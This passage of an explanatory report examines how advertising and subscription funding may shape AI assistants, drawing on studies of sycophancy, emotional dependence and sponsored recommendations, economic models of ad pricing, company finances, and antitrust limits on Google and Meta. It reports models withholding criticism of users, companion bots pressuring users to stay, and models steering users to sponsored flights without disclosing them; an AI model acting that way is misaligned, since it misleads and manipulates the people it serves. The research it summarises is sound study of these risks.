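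People who are struggling may receive the least criticism. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same posts twice, first as a description of someone else and then as a message from the user. When the models had judged the person's conduct wrong the first time, their replies to the user left out that judgment in 27.7% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 46.3% for Llama 3.3.

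Most of the models withheld more criticism when the researchers told them about the user's emotional state, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. However, the basic gap may be partly due to the instructions. The first prompt asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model might leave out a judgment because it wasn't explicitly asked for one.

### What happens over several weeks

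Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans because single conversations can't show whether flattery changes people's lives. Participants in three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, and a fourth group used no AI.

By the end of the trial, people who used the flattering model were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to have made ordinary company less satisfying by comparison. The effect is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure before the trial began.

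The MIT and OpenAI trial's results are more worrying, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it after four weeks, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

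Its results don't support a simple rule that a more engaging assistant does more harm. At the same level of use, people with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. That comparison is also hard to interpret because it adjusts for time spent, which the voice had increased.

A larger trial found that people can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, professed feelings and talked about themselves.

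In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people using the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

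The trial found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks, and people didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. They preferred moderate warmth to the most extreme version, which limits how relationship-seeking a company would want to make its AI.

A one-week A/B test of a warmer assistant would miss most of the later decline in its appeal. But Kirk and colleagues scheduled the conversations, so their trial doesn't show how much people would have chosen to use each version.

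### Benefits, and users who notice flattery

Some people get comfort from chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used an AI companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. On four of the seven days, they were less lonely after the session than a control group. But the control group's loneliness fell at least as quickly over the week, so the study is better evidence of short-term relief than of lasting improvement.

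A chatbot may also be the only support someone can get. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used general assistants for emotional support. Several had stopped therapy because of its cost, and one said they could not pay $200. Participants used chatbots when a therapist was unavailable or when they didn't want to burden their friends. Some felt dependent on the chatbots but kept using them. Taking the chatbot away could leave such people worse off, even if they would prefer to talk to a human.

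Users who notice flattery often find ways around it. In the Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues examined, some people skipped the compliments or told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. Others switched to a competitor, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI and used it only for practical tasks. One person abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

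Others valued the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation. By the researchers' rough count, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about flattery or similar behaviour, and 9% serious concerns. The posts don't show what share of users left.

Flattery can therefore drive away some of a company's users, but only those who recognise it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce the reply's effect on their judgment.

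### How to recognise unwanted use

Time spent doesn't show whether people wanted to spend it. Someone may be grateful for three hours of help with a tax return and regret 20 minutes with a companion they had been trying to leave. One way to tell wanted from unwanted use is to ask people in advance whether they would pay to limit their own access.

Suppose a woman spends two hours with a chatbot most evenings, and researchers offer her a lock that will close the app after 30 minutes each day for the coming week. If she would pay $3 for the lock, she expects to use the app more than she wants to. If she would have to be paid $10 to accept it, she probably values the other 90 minutes. The researchers should put some participants' choices into effect so that people have a reason to answer honestly.

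The timing of the question matters, because the same woman might pay for the lock on Sunday and pay to remove it on Wednesday night. This would suggest a problem with self-control, but her Wednesday might also have been worse than she expected, giving her a good reason to want company.

People who repeatedly try to cut down and fail provide similar evidence without an experiment. Shen and colleagues found accounts of such relapses, and of chatbot use interfering with other parts of life, in 334 Reddit entries. They had searched for posts about addiction, so the entries show that some people have this problem but not how many. Critics argue that there is too little evidence of serious impairment to call the problem an addiction.

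If people would pay to limit their use of an assistant, that would show they use it too much, but this test could miss harm from bad advice, because someone who thinks a flattering assistant is objective has no reason to limit it. Researchers could instead show people a neutral version's reply to the same question, then ask which assistant they wanted to keep. If many changed their minds, their original preference had depended on not seeing the alternative.

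The goodbye experiment comes closest to showing unwanted use, because most people in the conversations its researchers read repeated that they wanted to leave. But it lasted only minutes and involved an AI companion. These studies don't show how much of their AI use for everyday tasks, such as homework or trip planning, people would choose to give up.

### Testing the effect of funding

All of these experiments varied the chatbot's behaviour or how people used it. None randomly assigned a funding model, so they can't show whether advertising makes harmful behaviour more common than subscriptions do.

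If advertising makes assistants more engagement-seeking, it does so mainly by changing what the company decides to build. Comparing users who see ads with users who don't would not settle the question, because both groups would be using the same model.

In a closer test, a company would give several product teams the same model. For six months, half the teams would try to increase ad revenue and half would try to increase subscription renewals. The company would then randomly assign users to the resulting assistants and compare the quality of the advice, users' well-being and their willingness to pay for limits. Each side would need more than one team, because a difference between two teams might only reflect the people in them. Academic researchers could run a smaller version with simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did when they trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings.

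## Subscription-funded labs compared with ad-funded platforms

Without such experiments, economists have used models to predict the likely effects of ads and subscriptions. The predictions depend mostly on how much people mind ads and whether they can switch to a rival.

### When to leave an ad out

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University treat each question from a free user as a separate decision. The company can answer with an ad or without one. An ad earns money immediately but makes the person more likely to leave. An ad-free answer earns nothing that day, but the good experience makes the person more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The company should show an ad only if:

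chance the person reads the answer × ad revenue > future income lost by showing the ad

Suppose an ad on a question about running shoes would earn 3 cents if the person read the answer, and 90% of people would read it. The ad is worth 2.7 cents on average. If an ad-free answer raised the chance of a subscription by 1 in 5,000, and a subscriber was worth $190, the ad-free answer would be worth 3.8 cents, so the company should leave the ad out. If an ad on a hotel question would earn 10 cents, the company should show it, because at the same 90% reading rate it would be worth 9 cents.

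The cutoff differs between people. Those who strongly dislike ads and those who are close to subscribing should see fewer ads. The effect of computing costs depends on which users become more expensive to serve. If free answers become more expensive, the company has more reason to give ad-free answers to someone who is about to subscribe, because it can stop paying for that person's free use once they subscribe. If subscribers become more expensive to serve, the company has less reason to do this.

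Competition pushes the cutoff towards fewer ads, because people are less likely to read the answer at all when rivals improve. If the chance of someone reading it fell from 90% to 60%, the running-shoe ad would be worth only 1.8 cents.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that a better rival makes goodwill more valuable, but it could make goodwill less valuable. If a person will probably leave next month whatever the company does, the company has little reason to give up ad revenue today. Two other assumptions also favour ad-free answers, namely that an answer with an ad builds no loyalty, however useful it is, and that subscribers in the basic model never leave.

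In a simulation of 500 users, a company that showed many ads couldn't fully make up for them by switching to ad-free answers later. Competition among real assistants grew during 2026, yet OpenAI put ads in ChatGPT in 89 countries. Ads also became more profitable, which moves the model's cutoff the opposite way from competition, so OpenAI's expansion of ads doesn't refute the model.

### Who gains when a company adds ads

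Ji and colleagues model a single company that chooses the quality, price and number of ads on every plan it sells. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell who is who. If it makes a cheap plan better, some people who would have paid for an expensive one will choose the cheap one instead. A person's benefit from a plan is:

benefit = v × q × (1 − d × a) − price

Here v is how much the person values quality, q is the quality the company supplies, a is the amount of advertising from 0 to 1, and d is the share of quality lost at maximum advertising. Quality can fall because a sponsor influences a recommendation, or because people who distrust the company tell the assistant less.

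With subscriptions alone, the company offers nothing useful to the half of people who value quality least, because serving them would bring in too little and would tempt higher-paying customers to switch to a cheaper plan. If the company also sells ads, and better answers make those ads more valuable, it earns extra ad revenue by improving the cheap plan.

The table shows the result for one of the paper's illustrative sets of values, in which full advertising reduces an answer's quality by 60%. People are ranked by how much they value quality.

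| People | Subscriptions only | With ads allowed | Effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No useful service | None |
| Next 25% | No useful service | Useful service with full ads | Gain |
| Next 17% | Ad-free plan | Plan with full ads | Gain |
| Next 18% | Ad-free plan | Lower quality and some ads | Lose |
| Top 15% | Ad-free plan | Same plan, 5% to 8% more expensive | Lose |

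The top group pays more because its alternatives have become worse. Suppose a subscriber values an ad-free plan at $30 a month and a cheaper plan at $20, and the cheaper plan costs $8. The cheaper plan leaves the subscriber $12 better off, so the company can charge at most $18 for the ad-free one. If ads reduce the value of the cheaper plan to $17, that plan leaves the subscriber only $9 better off, and the company can charge up to $21 for the ad-free one.

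In the table's example, total consumer benefit falls by about 17% because the consumers who end up worse off lose more than the others gain. The company's profit rises by more than consumers lose.

Limiting ads can benefit consumers more than banning them or leaving them unlimited. Using different values from those in the table, Ji and colleagues calculate a total consumer benefit of 0.049 when ads are capped at 78% of the maximum, 0.042 with a ban and 0.032 with no cap. But that example assumes that full advertising reduces an answer's quality by 90%. With the table's values, where some people get no useful service, a slight cap would make consumers worse off because the company would stop serving some people whose service ads had paid for.

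These results all assume a monopoly. A ChatGPT subscriber can respond to a price rise by moving to Gemini or Claude, and PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms* reports that the average American user of AI already relies on two or three tools. ChatGPT's ad-free Plus plan still cost $20 in May 2026, three months after the ads began. Competition could explain the unchanged price, though a company can also raise the real price by tightening a plan's usage limits.

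The concern about people moving to cheaper plans applies even without a monopoly. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* describes four experiments with 1,063 people in total. Adding one ad-supported plan to a free plan and a subscription attracted free users, but some subscribers also moved down to it. With two ad-supported plans, free users still moved up and fewer subscribers moved down. People may choose differently with their own money than they did in these experiments.

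OpenAI loses $144 a year in subscription revenue when someone drops from Plus at $20 a month to Go at $8. Replacing that would take the ad revenue from 58 average users, at the December 2026 rate of about $2.50 per user a year.

### Ads that people trust too much

Ads may also harm people by persuading them to buy the wrong things. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) divides users into sophisticated ones, who know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, and naive ones, who underestimate how often this happens.

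Suppose a product is worth $100 to half of all people and nothing to the rest. Its ad convinces everyone the product suits and 40% of those it doesn't. Someone who finds the ad convincing has a 71% chance of liking the product, so it is worth $71 to them on average. A naive user who takes the ad at face value would pay up to $100.

In the model, an ad-funded platform earns most by showing naive users many ads. These users buy too much and end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Sophisticated users are also worse off, even if they avoid the platform, because demand from naive users lets the seller raise its price for everyone. Adding an ad-free plan makes matters worse, since the platform can then charge sophisticated users a fee and aim the ads at naive users.

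Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, because naive users overvalue the ads and so have too little reason to switch to a platform with fewer. People who buy disappointing products gradually become more sceptical, but in the model this only reduces the harm.

The model describes entertainment platforms, on which people spend a fixed amount of time. An assistant could reduce the harm if people asked it to check an advertiser's claims, but could increase the harm if people trusted an ad more because it appeared below advice they had asked for.

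An experiment on Facebook produced results more favourable to advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, studied 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of the ads for one group, who spent only 6% more time on Facebook. For another group, it replaced targeted ads with ads Facebook had chosen for other people, and this group spent 13% less time there in the long run.

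The researchers used these results to simulate other ways of paying for Facebook. Advertising earned about as much profit as a subscription and left users better off, mainly because a fee drove away far more people than ads did. When the simulated users could pay to avoid ads, about 17% did so, and the overall results barely changed.

These findings challenge Zhang and colleagues' assumption that ads drive people away, at least for a feed. They conflict less with Acemoglu and colleagues, because someone can tolerate an ad and still buy the wrong product after seeing it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also held content quality constant, so their comparison leaves out any harm from a company redesigning its product to hold people's attention.

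### Four companies with mixed incomes

Real companies don't fit neatly into the two types in these models. The table compares four of them. The prices for OpenAI's more expensive plans and for Meta AI come from The Next Web's *Meta sells AI subscriptions*, and most of Google's prices come from PYMNTS. The price of about $100 for one Google plan comes from Android Authority's *Why ChatGPT's new ad strategy is the best thing that's ever happened*, a June 2026 opinion piece.

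| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Subscriptions and business customers | Business customers | Advertising | Advertising |
| Monthly consumer prices in 2026 | Free, $8, $20, $200 | Free and paid plans | Free, $19.99, about $100, $249.99 | Meta AI: free, $7.99, $19.99. Muse: free, $20, $100 |
| Ads in the assistant | On the Free and Go plans | None | In AI Mode and AI Overviews, but not the Gemini app | None in Muse at launch |
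| Chats used to choose ads | Yes | No | Yes, in AI search | Yes, for Meta AI |
| Stated policy | Ads don't influence answers | Claude will stay ad-free | Had announced no ads for Gemini by June | Exploring income from commerce in Muse |

OpenAI is still a subscription-funded lab by revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune in December 2026. Ads were about 6% of that at the $3 billion annualized rate EconoTimes reported after Cyber Monday, up from 4% at the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion. ChatGPT's user base looks more like that of an ad-funded product, since more than 90% of its weekly users don't pay.

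OpenAI wants ads to become a much larger part of its business. The Next Web reported targets of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030. The 2026 target was probably out of reach by December, because most of the growth came late in the year. To grow from $3 billion to the 2030 target, ad revenue would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year for four years. With 1.2 billion users, $100 billion a year would be $83 per user, more than Meta currently earns per daily user across all its apps.

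Meta is cautiously moving the other way. In May 2026 it announced Meta AI subscriptions, starting in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. The Next Web estimated that they would bring in about $4.8 billion a year if 5% of Meta AI's users chose the $7.99 plan. That is less than 2% of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so Meta would remain an ad business even if the subscriptions sold well.

Muse gives people more control over their data than Meta's earlier AI products did. By default, Meta can use what people ask its models, but users can turn this off. Axios reported in September that Meta was also working on a version in which it could not see what happens in a user's workspace. If many people chose that version, Meta would find it harder to target ads using profiles built from their requests, and it would have to rely more on fees or commissions to pay for the agent.

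Elon Musk, who controls both the AI company xAI and the social network X, is building xAI's Grok assistant into X's ad system. He plans to sell AI-enhanced ads to companies that already advertise on X, so xAI doesn't need to find advertisers from scratch as OpenAI did.

Perplexity has retreated from ads to protect users' trust, but it had less potential ad revenue to give up than OpenAI because large advertisers want large audiences. In its early ad test, OpenAI could ask them to commit at least $200,000, according to PYMNTS.

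### Anthropic's promise to stay ad-free

Anthropic pledged to keep Claude ad-free on February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads. It also bought a Super Bowl commercial that mocked chatbots that show ads, as Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. It gave the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

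Anthropic objects even to ads that are separate from the answer, because they would reward the company for getting people to spend more time and return more often. It argues that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Developers also don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unintended effects.

The company concedes that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems. It refuses them anyway, arguing that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

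Anthropic's pledge is not binding. The company wrote that if it needed to revisit the policy, it would "be transparent about our reasons for doing so." It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings. It said that users, not advertisers, should initiate any dealings with outside businesses, but it did not say whether it would ever take a commission.

Giving up ads costs Anthropic very little at present. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. If Claude's roughly 245 million monthly users each brought in $2.50 a year from ads, Anthropic would earn about $600 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate, so ads would add less than 1%.

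Anthropic's pledge not to run ads in Claude would be harder to keep if Claude gained a billion free users, because ads would then bring in more money. It would also be harder to keep if business customers moved to cheaper models, because Anthropic would then have more need of ad revenue.

### What each kind of money buys

The fifth step in the case for ad platforms is that ad revenue pays for better models. Anthropic's finances are a problem for this argument. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, without any ads. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

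Anthropic's revenue also grew faster than its computing costs, which went from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in that later quarter, but had an operating loss for the first half of 2026.

Much of Anthropic's income comes from customers who pay for each use of a model, which gives the company its own reason to want longer answers and more steps in each task. But businesses that pay by use see the cost on their bills and can compare it with a rival's, which free users can't do.

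| | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $64.6 billion | Advertising |
| Google Search | $63.4 billion | Advertising |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | Business customers |

Meta's revenue was nearly four times Anthropic's, but Meta did not have the better model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which the score of 44 doesn't cover.

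The gap doesn't show that advertising leads to worse models, because Google also earns most of its revenue from ads and its Gemini 4 is among the strongest publicly available models. Google and Meta both rely mainly on ads but have had different results, so skill, research priorities and timing must matter a great deal.

An ad-funded company may not need the best model for every free user. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on the same index, eight points below Muse Wonder, but cost about a fiftieth as much per task. For a free AI agent that may one day serve a billion people, that saving could matter more than the eight points.

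Advertising profits would give Google and Meta a clearer advantage if investors became less willing to fund AI labs. Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter was more than twice Anthropic's revenue, and Alphabet can spend that money without asking investors for more. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. That is about six times the money Anthropic held in June, or 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money.

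Some of Anthropic's spending also goes to ad companies. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, and in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its stake than from its advertising business. Google can therefore profit when someone chooses Claude over Gemini, which makes it harder to tell from revenue who is winning.

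### People who can't pay

The best argument for ads is that they could fund services for people whom subscription fees exclude. But Ji and colleagues overstate this difference for today's assistants, because the subscription company they describe offers half of all people nothing useful. Subscribers and investors funded a free version of ChatGPT for more than three years before OpenAI introduced ads, and Anthropic also offers a free version of Claude.

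Ads therefore mainly affect how good free plans are and how long companies can afford them. OpenAI says ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. PYMNTS cites a projection that OpenAI would spend $14.1 billion in 2026 on the computing needed to run its models. A full year of ad revenue at the December pace would cover about a fifth of that. The projection may include the cost of serving paying customers. If so, ads would cover a larger share of the cost of serving free users.

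Ads bring in the least money in places where subscription fees exclude the most people, because advertisers pay less to reach people with little to spend. If advertisers paid a tenth as much in a poor country, the average yearly revenue of $2.50 per user would fall to 25 cents. For someone who asks one question a day, that is less than 0.07 cents per answer. A company could still offer these users a small, cheap model, or use money from richer countries to offer them a better one.

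Anthropic is trying to widen access in other ways. It gives nonprofits a large discount, has brought AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries, and says it may introduce cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. These measures help particular groups, but a lower price still excludes anyone who can't or won't pay it.

Apple pays for its AI features out of the price of its devices. Android Authority reports that even tasks that run in Apple's data centers are free and carry no ads, though some, such as image generation, have usage limits that people can pay to raise. This funding model avoids the incentives of advertising, but people who can't afford an Apple device can't use the features.

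### Whether funding affects behaviour

The flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether advertising makes a company's models more manipulative. Of the four leading models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often, which fits Anthropic's position on ads. But Gemini 3 Pro, from ad-funded Google, had the next-lowest rate, well below that of GPT-5.1, although OpenAI had not yet put ads in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5.1.

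Results also vary with what researchers measure. A ranking based on disclosure could look quite different, because Claude usually failed to mention the sponsorship.

Results on sycophancy are similarly mixed. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld criticism of users least often and Meta's Llama 3.3 most often. We would expect this order if ads caused sycophancy, but Llama 3.3 was much older, and Meta released it for anyone to download, not as an assistant designed to carry ads.

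The best-documented case of a sycophantic assistant, the GPT-4o update, came from a subscription-funded lab months before the lab began showing ads. Carrying ads also did not reliably predict which companion apps put the most pressure on users to stay.

There are too few large AI companies for comparisons between ad-funded and subscription-funded ones to settle whether funding affects test scores. If a test covered two companies of each kind, the ad-funded companies would get the two worst scores one time in six by chance, even if funding had no effect. With five of each kind, the ad-funded companies would get the five worst scores only one time in 252. Testing more models from the same company helps little, because the same staff train them in similar ways.

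Companies also use much the same training methods. If training on human ratings makes every company's models sycophantic, that could hide a smaller effect of advertising.

Even a clear difference would not show that funding caused it. A company whose leaders worry about manipulation may refuse ads and also train its models more carefully. Claude's low scores could result from those leaders' priorities, and Claude might score just as low if Anthropic sold ads.

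Researchers usually test a model directly rather than through the app the public uses. These tests can miss features that a company adds to increase use, such as reminders and suggested questions.

Researchers could learn more by comparing changes over time than by comparing companies at one moment. For example, they could give ChatGPT and Claude the same test before and after OpenAI introduced ads. Suppose ChatGPT's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 40% to 36% while Claude's fell from 30% to 20%. ChatGPT would have improved by 6 points less, and advertising might be the reason. But OpenAI changed many other things in 2026, so researchers would also need to see the gap widen as ads became more important to the company, and look for similar effects at other companies that began or stopped selling ads.

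In late 2026, Google ran ads in AI Mode but not in the Gemini app, which allows another comparison. Researchers could ask both products the same questions and count how often each recommends a product or invites another message. AI Mode is a search tool, so some differences would not be caused by ads. If Google puts ads in the Gemini app, researchers who have already recorded its answers could see what changes.

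## Legal limits on defaults, data sharing and chatbot ads

The case for the ad platforms depends on Google and Meta being able to use their existing businesses to promote an assistant, supply it with personal data and sell ads based on what people tell it. Competition, privacy and child-protection laws can restrict all three. So far, American and European authorities have mostly tried to stop the platforms from shutting out rivals, while leaving them free to promote their own assistants.

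### Paying for Gemini's place on a phone

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads that appear with search results. It had done so by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the exclusive default search engine.

Generative AI played almost no part in the 2023 trial, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies described it as a threat to Google's search business. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from using the same methods to promote Gemini. His remedies last six years. He explained them in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of September 2, and the court's *Final Judgment* (2025) made them binding on December 5.

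Google may still pay companies to install Gemini or make it the default, but the judgment limits what it can demand in return on devices sold in the United States.

| Google may | Google may not |
|---|---|
| Pay a phone maker to preinstall Gemini | Sign such a contract for more than one year |
| License its Play app store to phone makers | Require them to install Gemini in order to get it |
| Pay for Gemini's place on one phone | Make that payment depend on Gemini's place on other phones, or on the placement of Search or Chrome |
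| Pay Apple to make Gemini the default in one feature, such as Siri | Make that payment depend on other Apple features or devices, or stop Apple from promoting rival assistants |

A phone maker could therefore let Google pay for Gemini's place on its cheaper phones and OpenAI pay for ChatGPT's place on its expensive ones. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) pointed out that yearly renegotiation gives AI companies in particular a chance to compete for default placement.

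Google may win most of those negotiations anyway. Suppose a default position on 10 million phones is worth $5 per phone to Google, because Gemini also protects its search business, and $3 to a rival that has only an assistant. Google can win by paying slightly more than $30 million, and it can do the same every year.

Mehta also refused to make Google sell Chrome or show people a screen for choosing a search engine, and he rejected a general ban on Google favouring its own services. Google can still build Gemini into those services, which probably accounts for much of Gemini's reach.

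### Why the court allowed payments

The Justice Department and the states had asked Mehta to ban nearly all of Google's search-related payments. He agreed that a ban could open the market, but he thought it would leave phone makers and browser developers with two bad choices. They could keep Google as the default and receive nothing, in which case Google would save billions of dollars and lose few users. Or they could switch to a worse search engine that paid less.

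Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, testified that losing the payments could put it out of business. Phone companies said they might raise prices or cut features. Mehta also relied on the study by Allcott and colleagues, whose simulation found that making Bing the default everywhere would leave the average user worse off. An economist for the government had predicted that a ban could move 31% of searches to Google's rivals, but Mehta found that estimate too speculative.

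He also thought payments were less dangerous than at the time of the trial. Investors once avoided web search but were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that could compete with Google. If competition doesn't recover, he is prepared to reconsider a ban.

His reasons for allowing payments are weaker for assistants than for search. Phone makers had no search engine as good as Google's to switch to, but ChatGPT has more users than Gemini. If Google couldn't pay for Gemini's placement, OpenAI or another company might buy that placement, and customers would have less reason to complain.

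### Search data for AI companies

The judgment requires Google to share some search data with "Qualified Competitors", companies that meet security standards and plan to compete in the markets Google monopolized. These can include AI developers, so the data could help assistants that search the web before answering.

A qualified company can get three things:

- one copy of certain data from Google's index, including a list of web addresses and when Google last visited each page
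- data on what people searched for and how they used the results, at least twice during the six years
- Google's search results themselves, for up to 40% of the company's American queries in the first year and a falling share over the next four

Google provides the first two at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying them. The judgment requires it to provide search results only for queries from human users, not for "synthetic queries". An assistant often turns one question into several searches of its own, so this remedy's value to AI companies may depend on whether those searches count as synthetic.

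Mehta did not make Google share the data it uses to train Gemini, and his reasons cast doubt on the data network effect. Google had considered training its basic Gemini models on searches and clicks but decided the benefit didn't justify it. The government also failed to show that Google's larger store of search data made its AI answers better than its rivals'. In 2025, the court found no distinct advantage for the Gemini app in factual accuracy.

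The evidence on search is more mixed. One of Google's ranking systems learns from 13 months of searches and clicks, as much data as Bing receives in more than 17 years. But a newer system gave better results after training on a hundredth of the data earlier ones used.

The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) cites the trial court's finding that the extra searches Bing gets as the default in Microsoft's Edge browser on Windows computers helped it perform nearly as well as Google there. Allcott and colleagues had estimated that Google's data would help Bing only slightly. Both findings could be right if the data helps mostly with unusual searches, because an average also includes common searches, which Bing already answers well.

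### Privacy and the value of shared data

Search records can identify people even without their names, because someone may search for their own address, a rare illness and a local divorce lawyer in the same week. According to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, Google argued that sharing the data could threaten users' privacy and hurt search advertisers.

One protection is k-anonymity, which in its simplest form means releasing a record only if at least k people have an identical one. If k were 50, a search for the weather in Chicago would qualify for release, but a search for a lawyer in a village probably wouldn't. But rivals most need the rare searches that this method removes. When Google shared search data under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries, according to testimony cited by the US District Court for the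 District of Columbia.

Google has a commercial reason to remove too much data before sharing it, while its rivals benefit if it removes too little. The American judgment therefore lets the government choose the safeguards, with advice from a technical committee. Google then has up to six months to put them in place.

Even a generous release would leave Google's advantage in personal data intact, because it wouldn't include anyone's emails or photographs.

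### The appeals

Google began its appeal on January 16, 2026, and filed its opening brief on May 22, according to PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. It argues that it won its default positions with the best product and the best price. It also objects to extending the data remedies to AI companies, because AI products were not part of the markets the court found it had monopolized.

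Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on February 3. They don't dispute the decision on Chrome, but they want the appeals court to overturn Mehta's refusal to ban payments. They argue that, under a 1961 Supreme Court decision, he first had to decide whether competition would recover without a ban, and could weigh the harm to companies like Mozilla only if more than one remedy would work.

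The government also argues that Mehta gave too much weight to short-term losses. The study he cited did not estimate what consumers might gain over many years if search became competitive. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warned that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with what it had gained illegally.

In *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, the campaign group Economic Liberties says the ban should cover AI products too. It says Google has been paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default on Galaxy phones. Such payments show that Google values being the default, but they don't measure how many people use Gemini because of it.

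The limits on Gemini contracts apply during the appeals because Google did not ask to pause them, according to PYMNTS. Google did ask to pause the sharing of data and search results. Mehta refused on May 7 because sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data, according to Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026).

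The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government's latest proposals go beyond what Mehta intended.

Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court overturned the whole ruling, Google would also be free to sign longer contracts for Gemini. If the government won, Google might no longer be able to pay for search defaults, but it could still put Gemini in its own products.

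### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta controls access to WhatsApp, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to put its assistant there. In October 2025 it changed the terms of the service that lets businesses send and answer WhatsApp messages through software. The new terms, which took effect for existing users on January 15, 2026, barred AI developers from using the service to offer a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact, while Meta AI stayed in the app. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights.

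European competition authorities worried that Meta was using its strong position in messaging to gain a strong position in assistants. If Meta AI is the only general assistant in WhatsApp, people may get used to it, and what it remembers about them then makes switching harder. Newcomers would also lose a cheap way to reach people who don't want to install another app.

Meta replied that it had built the service for businesses to talk to their customers, and that chatbots strained its systems. It also argued that people can find other assistants through app stores, websites and search engines.

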